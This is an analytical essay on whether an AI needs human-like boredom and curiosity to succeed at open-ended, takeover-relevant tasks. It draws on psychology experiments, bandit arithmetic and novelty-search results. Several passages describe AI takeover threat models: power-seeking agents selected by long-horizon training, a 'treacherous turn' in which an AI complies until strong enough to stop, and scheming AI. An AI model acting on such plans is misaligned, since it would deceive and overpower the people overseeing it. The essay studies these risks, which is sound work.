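# Are human-like drives necessary for an AI to be competent at open-ended, takeover-relevant tasks?

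## What exactly is being claimed?

In writing on AI safety, a takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain and keep power over human affairs against human wishes. Many accounts of how that could happen involve an AI working for a long time on open-ended problems, which have no known method of solution. Humans rely on their drives when they do such work. A drive is a standing motivation that moves an agent to act whether or not the act serves its other goals. For example, a bored person stops a task, or a curious person opens a box, without first working out what there is to gain. This raises the question of whether boredom, curiosity and a taste for novelty are part of what makes a mind good at open-ended work. If they are, an AI without them might get stuck long before it could take over.

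An unusually direct statement of the idea appears in the comments under Jessica Taylor's *A case for AI alignment being difficult* (2023). Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the post to explain in her own terms why it may be hard to give AI systems goals compatible with human values. She had learned this model of the problem mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, who had offered boredom as an example of a human value. Taylor thought boredom was a poor example because it is "instrumental to other values", meaning that it helps people get other things they want. She preferred pain avoidance.

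Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, asked Taylor what she meant. She answered that boredom makes a person explore, and exploring leads them to useful things to do, which can earn money, signal ability or build friendships. She added that she doesn't worry about "an AI that fails to get bored" taking over, provided it otherwise resembles a human, because it would be "ineffective at accomplishing open-ended things".

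Byrnes disagreed, and began with the example of fear of heights. The fear is useful because dying in a fall would prevent a person from achieving anything else. But people are born with it rather than reasoning their way to it, and they would have it even if they grew up somewhere it was useless. Its usefulness explains why it evolved, which is a separate question from how it works within a person's lifetime.

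On takeover, Byrnes held roughly the opposite view to Taylor's. He would have a designer who is building a human-like AI, and who cares only about capability, include innate boredom during the AI's "childhood" and then let the drive "gradually fade to zero over time". By then the AI would have learned metacognitive strategies (ways of watching and steering its own thinking) that do the same job more flexibly.

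Taylor conceded part of the point. She still thought people learn a good part of their fears, since mountain climbers, for example, must use mechanical reasoning to tell which heights are dangerous. But she agreed that instincts like curiosity help most at the beginning of life, and that "over time they can be learned as instrumental goals", meaning goals an agent pursues because they help with others. She did not withdraw the remark about takeover, but the concession removes much of its support, because an AI that can learn to do what boredom does could be effective without getting bored. Her post also suggests this, since it lists rules for balancing exploration (trying uncertain options to learn about them) against exploitation (using the best option known) among the general methods likely to help a problem-solving system.

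This was a short, informal exchange, and neither side presented experiments. Taylor's remark also concerns only a human-like mind with one part removed, so it is weak evidence about minds that never relied on that part. Similarly, a plucked bird can't fly, but this doesn't show that flight requires feathers, since bats fly without them.

### What "drive" could mean

Boredom is first of all a feeling. In *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, Andra Geana and colleagues (2016) suggest that uninformative behaviour may have become associated with unpleasant experiences such as boredom. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* treats such states as possible signals of how much information is worth to an organism. If the claim is that competence requires the feeling itself, it implies that a competent AI must be conscious. Neither Taylor nor Byrnes commits to that,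 and behaviour alone could hardly settle it, because a program that leaves a dead end looks the same from outside whether or not staying there felt unpleasant.

"Drive" can also mean a built-in preference for novelty, with or without a feeling attached. Yudkowsky (2009), in *In Praise of Boredom*, describes what the human version prefers. People don't want to get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence, but they do want to get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever, even if the colour of the pixels changes. They value novelty in activities they can still learn from. Yudkowsky argues that people now want this novelty for its own sake, as a terminal goal. The preference probably evolved because it got animals to explore, but people now have it apart from that purpose, much as they enjoy sex while using birth control.

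The loosest reading covers any mechanism that ends fruitless repetition. *Against Against Boredom*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, compares this to simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. A simple search accepts only changes that improve its current solution, so it stops at a local maximum, a solution better than all its neighbours but perhaps far from the best. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a change for the worse, with probability e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the amount by which the change lowers the score and T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls during the run. The search therefore wanders a good deal at first and hardly at all by the end. This is close to the schedule Byrnes proposed for boredom, but the algorithm is only a few lines of code, and nobody would say it has a taste for novelty.

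Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings. If "boredom" means any mechanism for abandoning a failed attempt, "competence needs boredom" is nearly a truism, since an agent without one will do badly at any long task where first attempts fail. But a counter that stops the agent after twenty failures is such a mechanism, and it isn't especially human. The claim is more interesting if "boredom" means a preference for novelty, but it is also much easier to doubt. Yudkowsky calls the human emotion "a way of exploring, but not the only way" for an ideal agent. An agent might instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much better it expects to do if it learns something before it acts, and move on when the estimate drops.

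### When an agent would need it

Byrnes's childhood example adds a question of timing. During training, developers adjust a system by letting it practise on data and tasks. During action, the resulting system works on whatever task it has. In a child the two run together, but in an AI they can come apart. Developers can give a learning agent a curiosity reward, an extra reward for surprising, new or informative experience, and switch it off once the agent has learned to explore. What remains may be a skill at exploring with no preference for novelty behind it. (Whether learning agents need such a reward in the first place is a matter for experiment.)

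Taylor's reassurance depends on when an agent needs boredom. She was talking about an AI that doesn't get bored while it is trying to do things in the world. If agents need boredom only while they learn, we can't judge a finished agent's competence by its lack of boredom.

The division is less clear for an agent that keeps learning on the job. Each unfamiliar field could return it to an early stage of learning, where a drive that had faded might be useful again. Even then, a designer could make the drive active only in unfamiliar fields rather than permanently.

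### Which tasks, and what counts as getting stuck

An open-ended task doesn't come with a set of steps to follow, and sometimes it doesn't come with a measure of success either. Taylor's post contains a range of examples. Multiplying large numbers is not open-ended, because there is a procedure and a right answer. Proving Fermat's last theorem has a clear test of success, because a formal system can check the proof, but the steps are unknown at the start. Space exploration leaves even the measure of success partly open, because people can disagree about what they want from it.

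A takeover-relevant task is a long task that would help an AI gain or keep power against human wishes. The broad kinds are research, gathering resources and adapting to opponents. These tasks only partly overlap with open-ended ones. Writing a great novel is open-ended but has little to do with takeover. Taylor discusses an AI and robotics system that could remake its own hardware, from mining metal to manufacturing chips, and so no longer depend on humans. That ability would matter a great deal for takeover, but much of the work is industrial work that people already know how to do. Evidence that AIs without drives fail at open-ended work is therefore not yet evidence that they would fail at everything a takeover might require.

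A threat model describes how harm could come about and the abilities and motives it requires. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes one in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). In his account, developers train an AI by rewarding results on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. Enough of that training selects for misaligned agents, because acquiring resources and power helps with so many such tasks. Hubinger had earlier put the chance of this being catastrophic at 20 to 25%. He does not name boredom or curiosity among the agents' motives. If the claim about drives bears on this threat model, it is because an agent without human-like drives would still want power for instrumental reasons but lack some ability it needed to get it.

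Human-like drives could also make an AI worse at these tasks. Taylor's post describes the "treacherous turn", in which an AI with long-term goals complies with human instructions until it is strong enough to stop. That plan requires a lot of patience with dull work, so an agent that could not stand repetition would presumably be worse at it.

As for getting stuck, the word "stalling" has to cover at least three failures:

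- **Repetition without progress.** The agent does much the same thing again and again, and gains neither results nor information.
- **Stopping early.** The agent declares the job finished, or goes idle, while useful work remains.
- **Failing to drop a dead approach.** The agent keeps changing details inside a plan that no longer has a realistic chance.

The last is the hardest to spot because the agent looks busy. As in the recoloured Mario level, each attempt differs from the one before, but the agent learns nothing from any of them. It is also easy to diagnose too soon. If a laboratory's first forty compounds fail, it may be on a hopeless track, or it may be doing good work where each compound has a one-in-a-hundred chance of success. The fair test is whether a competent agent with the same information would have moved on.

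An AI that keeps repeating the same action has not necessarily stalled. Yudkowsky's standard example is a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible. His essay *In Praise of Boredom* predicts that it would first put a lot of effort into finding better ways to harvest resources and make paperclips. As further research yielded less, it would shift its effort to production and use the best method it had found over and over. A human would find this unbearable, but by the AI's own measure it would be working perfectly, and it would already have done all the exploration worth doing in its early research.

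The three failures don't all suggest a lack of boredom, either. Boredom might stop an agent from repeating itself or persisting with an approach that isn't working, but it would probably make early stopping worse, since bored people often quit. An agent can also repeat itself because it has forgotten what it already tried, or because it got no feedback that the attempt failed. A failure would support the claim about drives if it disappeared when the agent was given something like boredom, but persisted when the agent was given a better memory or clearer feedback instead.

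### Two reassurances from one premise

The claim that competence needs human-like drives can be reassuring in two ways. In Taylor's version, an AI without the drives is too incompetent to be dangerous. In the other, a competent AI must have human-like drives, so it shares at least some human values, and a future in its hands would contain something people could recognise as good. Both follow logically from the same claim, but they can't both reassure us about the same AI, because one requires the drives to be missing and the other requires them to be present.

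Even if an AI without human-like drives would be too incompetent to take over, this offers limited reassurance because developers may add those drives. As Byrnes's imagined designer illustrates, if boredom makes an AI better at valuable work, people who want that work done have a reason to build boredom in. The more an AI needs the drive, the stronger that reason is, and the less anyone should count on the drive staying absent. Byrnes himself is not reassured, and in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) he expects future AI to be "egregiously misaligned and scheming" unless someone makes a conceptual breakthrough first.

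Yudkowsky puts boredom in his top three human qualities, with sympathy and consciousness, and thinks the loss of any one would destroy most of the expected value of the future. If competence brought human-like boredom with it, any AI able to take over would share one of these qualities with us. Yudkowsky warns against this inference. Every rational agent has to balance exploring against exploiting, he says, but it doesn't follow that every rational agent gets bored as humans do, and his counterexample is the paperclip maximizer. Even if the inference held, it would offer little reassurance by his own account, because an AI with boredom but no sympathy would still lack a quality without which most of the value is lost. Such an AI might fill the galaxy with endless variety and leave no room for people.

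Both reassuring arguments also depend on knowing which drives an AI has, which is unsettled for systems that learn from human writing. In the same comment thread, Roger Dearnaley argued that language models pick up human failings, including deceit, greed and a drive for power, by learning to simulate people. Taylor replied that she saw little alignment problem with language models because they approximate human-like agency. If Dearnaley is right, an AI could acquire human-like drives without anyone designing them in, and a desire for power might come with its desire for variety.

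## What does boredom do for a mind, and can calculation do it instead?

The claim that competence requires boredom is based on humans, and boredom does seem useful to them. Psychologists mostly treat it as a signal that a person could be putting their mind to better use, though they disagree about what triggers it.

Some theories explain boredom by opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by carrying on. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that mental effort feels unpleasant when other activities look like a better use of the same attention. Other theories hold that people get bored when they can learn nothing more from an activity, either because they have mastered it or because it contains no pattern to learn. *Boredom and curiosity* (Seiler and Dan, 2024) compares boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite. Boredom makes a person want to leave a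 monotonous situation without much indication of where to go next, while curiosity draws them towards something in particular.

Trudel, Risko and colleagues, in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, prefer an analogy with how the body regulates its temperature. They think people try to keep their mental engagement within a comfortable range, and that boredom is one sign of having left it. The range can shift, so somebody who comes to expect constant stimulation will be bored more often. If this is right, boredom partly serves a need for engagement. An AI may not have that need, in which case it would lose nothing by lacking the signal.

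### How bored people behave

Geana and colleagues, in *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration*, tested the information theory of boredom on Princeton undergraduates. Twenty-five of them played a game in which a machine produced numbers between 0 and 100, and earned points for predicting each one accurately. In "Gaussian" games the numbers clustered around a fixed average, so players could learn to guess better. In "Random" games every number was equally likely, so there was nothing to learn. In "Certain" games the screen showed the next number before the player had to answer, so a perfect score took no thought.

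The players rated their boredom on a slider as they played. They found the Certain games most boring, then the Random games, then the Gaussian games. They tended to be less bored in games where their predictions were improving, although this explained only about a quarter of the variation in the averaged ratings.

The researchers then let twenty students leave a game at any time by pressing a reset button, which started a new game of a random type. Accuracy earned a bonus of up to $7. The Certain games paid best, because players only had to copy the number on the screen, but nobody stayed in one for the full hundred turns. The students gave up money to leave a task they had already solved. They stayed longest in the Gaussian games. *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task* also found that people avoid situations that offer them little information.

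Geana and colleagues suggest two ways this could still be sensible. The students might have learned to recognise and drop Random games sooner by seeing more games. Or people may have a general bias towards exploring that is useful in ordinary life, where there is more to discover than in a laboratory game. But an agent that never got bored would have done better on the measure that set the students' pay, because it would have stayed in each Certain game until the end.

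In the last experiment, forty students spent twenty minutes choosing between two slot machines, after seeing one pay out three times and the other only once. The researchers told some students that they would watch an interesting video afterwards, and others that they would count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Those expecting the video found the slot machines more boring. The more bored students were, the more often they tried the less familiar machine, but only when a game had several choices left.

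The later task was irrelevant to which machine to pick, so boredom seems to respond to how attractive a person's alternatives are in general, including ones they can't take yet. However, each group had only about ten people, and the link between boredom and exploring was a correlation.

A later study, *On-task errors drive effort avoidance more than opportunity costs* (Embrey, Mason and colleagues, 2025), gave the opportunity-cost theory less support. It varied the alternatives available to people doing a demanding task. Offering more money for an alternative changed neither how people felt about the main task nor how well they did it. Making the alternative more enjoyable may have changed how people felt, which fits the slot-machine result, but their speed and accuracy didn't change to match. Embrey and colleagues think a dislike of making errors might explain more than opportunity costs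 do. So the feeling may well respond to alternatives, but it is unclear how much it affects what people do.

Boredom can also steer people badly. Tam and Inzlicht, in *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, ran seven experiments with 1,223 people and concluded that people skip between videos to escape boredom, but that skipping makes them more bored. Trudel and colleagues link proneness to boredom with problem gambling, drug use and lapses of attention. A long project requires both exploring and exploiting, and Bieleke and Wolff (2021) argue in *It's not a bug, it's boredom* that because boredom biases people towards exploring, they need willpower to keep exploiting what they have.

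This research shows that boredom often arises when there is a good reason to move on. None of it compared people who get bored with people who can't, so it doesn't show that a mind needs boredom to notice that reason and act on it.

### The same decision as arithmetic

Two levers are enough to show how an agent could settle the trade-off between exploration and exploitation without boredom.

Suppose a known lever pays 0.5 every time. An unknown lever pays 0.9 every time with probability 0.2, and otherwise pays 0.1 every time. A single pull reveals which kind it is. The expected payment from that first pull is

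0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26,

so trying the unknown lever costs 0.5 − 0.26 = 0.24 on average. In return, there is a 0.2 chance that the agent finds a lever paying 0.4 more than the one it has. That is worth 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for each later pull. If the lever turns out to be bad, the agent goes back to the known one and loses nothing further. Trying therefore pays when 0.08 times the number of later pulls exceeds 0.24, which means when more than three pulls remain afterwards.

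| Pulls left after the trial | Expected total if the agent never tries | Expected total if it tries once, then uses the better lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.58 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 5.48 |
| 99 | 50.00 | 57.68 |

This calculation doesn't include any drive. The agent tries the new lever because it expects to earn more that way. After one pull it has nothing useful left to learn, so it stops exploring and pulls the better lever until the end.

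A built-in taste for novelty would do this job worse. Suppose an agent ignores the future and values a new lever as if its reward were 0.3 higher. It will try the unknown lever even on the last pull, when the knowledge is useless, because 0.26 + 0.3 is more than 0.5. If the bonus is only 0.1, it will never try the lever, even with a thousand pulls to come and an expected gain of nearly 80. No fixed bonus works in both cases, because the value of the information depends on how long the agent has to use it.

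Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, use the same kind of sum as a theory of human boredom. In their model, the full value of an action is Q + VOI, where Q is the reward the agent expects from it now and VOI is the value of information, the expected improvement in later choices. For the first pull of the unknown lever, Q is 0.26 and VOI is 0.08 times the number of later pulls. They propose that boredom is how it feels when the value of exploring elsewhere has grown. (Mental fatigue, in their account, is the corresponding feeling for the value of stopping to think.)

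Their model also covers a world that changes. One lever always pays 1. The other starts at 0, and at every step its payment goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, whether or not anybody pulls it. Until the agent pulls the moving lever, its best guess of that lever's payment stays at 0 but becomes less certain. After one step, the moving lever can't be better than the steady one. After four steps, it has a 4 in 16 chance of paying 2 and a 1 in 16 chance of paying 4, so pulling it to check raises the expected payment of every later pull by at least (4 × 1 + 1 × 3)/16, or about 0.44. Checking gives up 1 on average, so it is worthwhile if at least three pulls follow.

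From the outside, this agent appears to get bored. It pulls the steady lever for a while, checks the other one, and goes back if the other is worse. It checks because it has grown less certain about the lever it wasn't using. This matters for long tasks in the real world, where prices move and opponents adapt, because an agent that calculates would keep exploring after the start.

Similar calculations apply to leaving a task altogether. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* applies foraging theory to information. In that theory, an animal should leave a berry bush once the bush yields less than the animal could expect on average elsewhere. *Mathematics for and by human cognition* (2026) takes a comparable approach to problem-solving, defining the return on a step of thinking as ΔV/c, the progress made divided by the cost of the step. Tedium arises when a long run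 of repetitive steps has a high total cost and achieves little, and frustration arises when attempts keep failing. Both are evidence that carrying on in the same way will have a high cost. An agent that recorded its progress and costs could get that evidence from the record.

### The case that a mind can do without the emotion

Writers on AI safety have used this kind of reasoning to argue that an AI needn't share human boredom or curiosity. Yudkowsky adds two points to his paperclip example in *In Praise of Boredom*. First, an agent with no taste for novelty will usually find that trying something new has a lower expected value than using the best method it has, so it would explore less than a person, and only where exploring has the higher expected value. Second, it might not explore by trial at all, because it can often work out by reasoning which methods are worth trying.

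A commenter on the essay doubted that novelty is as central to people as Yudkowsky supposes, since many seem happy to keep winning the same way year after year. If so, the human drive for novelty is weaker or more varied than the argument about competence assumes, and many people are competent without much of it.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares curiosity to self-preservation. An AI can't fetch the coffee if a truck has run it over, so an effective AI will discard plans that involve walking in front of trucks. It doesn't need to fear death to do this, because it can work out that a wrecked robot can't deliver coffee. Similarly, an effective AI has to notice what surprises it and investigate until it understands, which is what curiosity gets people to do. Soares argues that needing to behave this way doesn't mean the AI must feel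 curious as people do, let alone value discovery for its own sake.

The fullest version is *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that an agent can learn without enjoying discovery, by estimating what a piece of information is likely to be worth and pursuing it for that reason. It therefore rejects the claim that a superintelligence would have to give itself a love of discovery to learn anything, calling this a false dilemma between delight in finding things out and total indifference to the unknown.

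The essay then asks whether an agent that already does this would want to add delight in discovery. It imagines an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes. The AI can predict that it would be glad of the change afterwards, but also that it would then spend resources on enjoying discoveries and make fewer cubes, so it declines. The essay compares the change to taking a drug that makes people love opening car doors. People open car doors to get into cars, and enjoying the doors themselves wouldn't make anyone better at buying groceries.

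The essay's example for boredom is an AI that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake but can't work out the recipe in advance. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them over a million years, never trying the same cheesecake twice. Once it expected almost nothing from further improvement, it would switch all at once to the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. This is the lever problem on a much larger scale, and the AI never gets stuck. It would know that a human would be bored, but it wouldn't care.

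But the example makes deciding when to stop look easier than it usually is. In it, the AI's tastes never change, and it knows that no fundamentally different kind of cheesecake remains. An AI trying to outmanoeuvre people wouldn't have either advantage. It should keep exploring as long as its opponents could surprise it, and it would have to estimate the chance of surprises unlike any it had seen.

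### Is boredom universal after all?

Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on LessWrong in those years, replied that an unusual example had misled Yudkowsky. He argued that the main behavioural sign of boredom is a tendency not to keep sampling the same region of a search space, and that any efficient searcher shows this tendency while most of the space is unexplored. In his view, the paperclip maximizer stops showing it only because it has nothing useful left to find. Tyler concluded that boredom is a universal instrumental value, meaning that it would be useful to agents with almost any goal. He added that human boredom also varies with the activity, since people tire of some activities quickly and mostly don't tire of food or sex.

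Yudkowsky responded in 2011 that the exploration–exploitation trade-off does have a common solution, but that it leads to a future people would regard as boring and worthless. By then the two largely agreed about competence, since both expected a capable agent to avoid pointless repetition while there was something to learn. They still disagreed about whether a world shaped by that kind of boredom would be any good.

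Tyler's position doesn't support the idea that an AI without boredom would be too incompetent to take over. If every efficient searcher has boredom in Tyler's sense, then a capable AI has it too.

In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argues that even curious behaviour isn't universal and emerges only under particular conditions. The environment has to contain something unpredictable but learnable. The agent has to be able to use what it learns, remember it, and live long enough for the benefit to outweigh the effort of learning. On this account, plants are never curious because they can't act on discoveries, and old animals are less curious than young ones because they have less time to benefit from them. If any condition is missing, curiosity isn't useful, so neither evolution nor training would produce it.

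AI systems can differ from animals on several of these conditions. A kitten has to play to learn to hunt because nobody can copy an adult cat's skills into its brain, but developers can copy a trained network into every new robot. Copies can also pool their experience. Suppose a hundred copies of an agent face the same two levers, and one tries the unknown lever while the rest stay with the known one. The trial still loses 0.24, but all hundred can use the answer in the next round, for a gain of 0.08 × 100 = 8.

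The copies needn't be curious. Gwern mentions a method called posterior sampling, in which each copy picks one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it is, and acts as if it were true. About twenty of the hundred copies would assume that the unknown lever pays 0.9 and pull it, while the other eighty would assume that it pays 0.1 and leave it alone. Gwern likens such agents to fanatics because each one is closed-minded, but the group explores well.

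Gwern's essay reports no experiments, and its main practical example is more ambiguous than Gwern allows. Gwern cites GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, as a system that does very well although its designers built in no such drives. But GPT-4 learned from human writing, which records what curious people found by exploring. Gwern does list human data among the reasons an AI might not need to explore for itself, but this works only if the data contains the answers. On a problem nobody has solved, an AI has to find things out some other way, though it could still use pooled trials or calculation.

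### When the sum is too hard

The lever example is easy because the agent knows almost everything that matters: that there are two levers, what each might pay, how likely each payment is and how many pulls remain. Agents rarely know this much in real problems. Agrawal and colleagues write that computing the value of information exactly is "typically intractable except for particular special cases".

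Full calculation is difficult partly because each result changes which question is worth asking next, so the agent has to follow every chain of choices and results. With ten levers that each either give a reward or don't, every pull has twenty combinations of choice and result. Twenty pulls give 20 to the power of 20 possible histories, or about 10 to the power of 26. Clever methods avoid most of this work for some problems with convenient structure, but not for starting a company or designing a drug. Calculating also takes time that the agent could have spent acting.

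Unknown unknowns are harder for a calculating agent, because it can't even list the possible answers. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* considers this objection using the example of a patch of dirt that looks slightly odd. A curious person digs there for no particular reason and finds treasure, but a calculating agent seems to have no basis for calculating whether to dig, since it has no reason to expect treasure.

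The essay answers that the agent can learn from the record of past surprises. It can group together things that turned out to be useful for reasons nobody could have foreseen, notice which oddities tend to belong to that group, and set a policy for when to investigate. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but dig up discoloured ground only when digging is easy. Suppose an agent has spent a minute checking each of 200 minor oddities, and three of the checks saved it two hours each. The checks took 200 minutes and saved 360, so the next one is worth making even though the agent doesn't know what it will find.

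This works, but the essay doesn't address one weakness. If the most valuable surprises are very rare, an agent's own record will probably contain none of them. An agent that has made 200 checks has learned very little about finds that turn up once in 10,000. Evolution drew on vastly more trials, so an inherited urge to investigate odd things may contain information that no individual could have gathered. I think this is the best argument for drives, because a creature that dropped the urge and relied on its own short record might well do worse.

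However, the argument supports only a need for the information. Animals can inherit it only as urges and instincts. An AI could get it from the recorded history of human discovery, or from the pooled experience of many copies, and use it as a set of estimates. Those estimates might also suit modern problems better than human curiosity does. As the essay points out, people enjoyed the story that Thor throws the lightning, and students often find the far more useful mathematical explanation dull.

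In practice, agents that can't do the full sum use rules of thumb. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes a common one, which is to concentrate on the parts of the environment one is most uncertain about. It is often efficient, though people don't always follow it and sometimes avoid uncertainty instead. A standard rule in computer science, the upper confidence bound, turns the idea into a formula. The agent chooses the lever with the highest score, where the score is the lever's average payment so far plus a bonus of

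√(2 ln n / nᵢ).

Here n is the total number of pulls and nᵢ is the number of times the agent has pulled that lever. After 100 pulls, the bonus is about 0.31 for a lever pulled 96 times and about 1.52 for one pulled four times. The bonus shrinks as the agent pulls a lever more often and grows slowly while the agent neglects it. Agrawal and colleagues use another rule for environments that change, in which the value of checking a place drops to zero after a visit and then climbs back towards a maximum. Neither rule requires the agent to imagine what it might discover.

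These rules assume that raising the agent's score generally brings it closer to the best solution. They help less in a deceptive landscape, where steps that raise the score lead away from that solution.

### Is a rule of thumb a drive?

If real agents need rules like these, one could argue that the rules are themselves drives. Whether that is right depends on which meaning of "drive" is used.

If boredom means a feeling, a program doesn't need it to explore using a formula such as the upper confidence bound. The program can compute a square root and pick the larger of two numbers, and it will explore just as well if it has no experiences. It would be harder to judge whether a large network that had learned its own rule felt anything, but its exploring would not be evidence that it did.

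If boredom means any mechanism that ends fruitless repetition, then all of these rules count as boredom, and so does the exact calculation with the two levers. Under that definition, the claim is nearly a truism. Engineers sometimes use the word this broadly. *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* (2018) describes a learning agent whose "boredom" is a term that lowers the value of information it has already absorbed, so its curiosity moves on to something else.

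The difficult case is boredom as a built-in preference for novelty. One test is to make the information worthless and see whether the agent will still give up reward for it. The upper confidence bound does badly on this test. Suppose the agent from the last example has one pull left. The lever it knows well has averaged 0.5 and the other has averaged 0.3. Their scores are 0.81 and 1.82, so the agent pulls the worse lever and collects information it will never use. A rule that the agent follows whether or not it helps is a drive by this report's definition, even if it is only one line of code. The Princeton students who walked away from the best-paying games seem to have behaved similarly, although they may have learned something by leaving.

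So the claim about drives is partly true. An agent that can't compute the value of information, and can't tell when its rules of thumb have stopped being useful, may need something that works like a drive. But that drive needn't be human-like. It needn't resemble the human taste for moderately novel experiences or make the agent value variety when exploring no longer helps.

An agent that can examine its own rules is in a better position because it can treat them as tools. It can use the upper confidence bound in the middle of a long task and drop it before the last pull, as a chess player stops protecting pawns when a sacrifice wins the game. Byrnes expected a maturing AI to make much the same change by replacing innate boredom with learned strategies.

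Not every AI will complete that change. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* considers calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but concedes in a footnote that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop instincts and desires about information. These would be real drives, shaped by whatever its training rewarded. For example, the AI might feel compelled to test every unfamiliar software tool it came across, and still be content to read the same log file ten thousand times.

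## Why does a search that only chases its goal get stuck?

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses a Chinese finger trap to show what makes a problem deceptive. Pulling your fingers apart tightens the trap, even though it seems the obvious way to free them. To get out, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards.

The computer scientists Lehman and Stanley think that the more ambitious a goal is, the more likely it is to have this structure. Their experiments are probably the best evidence for the idea that competence needs a taste for novelty. In some of them, a search that looked only for new behaviour reached the goal far more often than a search that aimed at it.

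### A trap made of five bits

A small test problem shows how such a search can get stuck. The search has to find the best string of five bits, each 0 or 1, and the only information it gets about a string is its score, or fitness. The string 11111 scores 5. Any other string scores 4 minus its number of ones.

| Number of ones | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings with that many | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
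| Fitness | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

The problem is an old one. *Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* credits it to Ackley in 1987 and to Deb and Goldberg in 1991.

Suppose the search starts at 11010, flips one bit at a time and keeps only improvements. The string has three ones, so it scores 1. Switching on a fourth bit would lower the score to 0, so the search rejects that change. Switching one off raises the score to 2, so the search moves to 01010, then to 01000, and then to 00000, which scores 4. It stops there because any single flip lowers the score. From 26 of the 32 possible strings, the search can only end at 00000. The five strings with four ones are each one flip from the best string, 11111, but each also has four other improving flips that lead away from 11111.

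To get from 00000 to something better, the search has to flip all five bits at once. If each bit flips with probability one fifth, the chance is (1/5)⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A search can manage those odds, but for a ten-bit version of the trap, with each bit flipping with probability one tenth, the chance is 1 in 10 billion. Researchers also combine traps into longer problems. A 50-bit problem made of ten five-bit traps has one best string and 1,023 others where the search can get stuck, according to the formula in *iBOA* (2008).

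Suppose the search ignores fitness and keeps a string only if its number of ones is new. From 00000, any flip produces a string with one 1, which is a new count. The next string kept must have two ones, then three, and so on. The last step is the slowest, because only one of the five possible flips gives a new count. On average the whole walk takes 1 + 5/4 + 5/3 + 5/2 + 5 tries, or about 11. The search reaches 11111 without selecting for it, although somebody has to look at the scores to know that it is the answer.

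Much of this success comes from choosing the right definition of "new". The 32 strings have only six possible counts, and the best string is at the end of the list. A search that kept any string it hadn't seen before could have tried most of the 32 before finding the best one. With 20 bits, there would be over a million strings but only 21 counts.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, turned this idea into a general method in 2008. They took their inspiration from natural evolution, which has no final goal but keeps producing new forms. The method is a modified evolutionary algorithm. An ordinary one keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each of them for fitness, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers with random changes. Novelty search replaces the fitness score:

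1. The researcher chooses a description of behaviour. For a robot in a maze, this might be the place where it ends up.
2. The program runs each candidate and records its behaviour.
3. It compares that behaviour with the rest of the population and with an archive of earlier behaviours. The candidate's novelty is its average distance to the k most similar ones, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour of x and the sum runs from 1 to k. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15.
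4. If the novelty is above a threshold, the program adds the behaviour to the archive.
5. The most novel candidates reproduce, and the program returns to step 2. It also checks whether any candidate has reached the goal, but only so that it knows when to stop.

For example, suppose earlier robots stopped 2, 3, 3 and 4 metres along a corridor, and k is 3. A new robot that stops at 3 metres is 0, 0 and 1 metres from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.33. One that stops at 9 metres scores 5.67. A robot that never leaves the start scores 2.67, which is higher than the score of the one that stopped at 3 metres, even if the exit is at 3.5 metres.

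The archive keeps the search from drifting back to places it has already covered, which a random walk would do. Lehman and Stanley combined novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that begins with very small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so simple behaviours come first. Once the search has used those up, it mostly has to build more complex networks to find anything new.

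### The robots in the maze

The 2011 experiments put a simulated robot in a maze. Six sensors measured the distance to nearby walls and four showed the rough direction of the goal, but the robot couldn't see the maze from above. A small neural network turned the sensor readings into steering and speed.

In the fitness-based runs, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so a robot could earn a good score by driving into one. In the novelty runs, a robot scored higher the farther it finished from where other robots had finished. A third set of runs picked parents at random. All three sets of runs used the same version of NEAT, and each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

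| | Novelty search | Fitness-based search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average robots tested | 18,274 | 56,334 | – |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with outer walls opened | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the hard maze, fitness-based search, which aims at the goal, did no better than choosing parents at random. The medium-maze result varied a lot from run to run, but it has been replicated. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reran the comparison and found that novelty search needed 19,814 tests on average, while fitness-based search needed 48,186.

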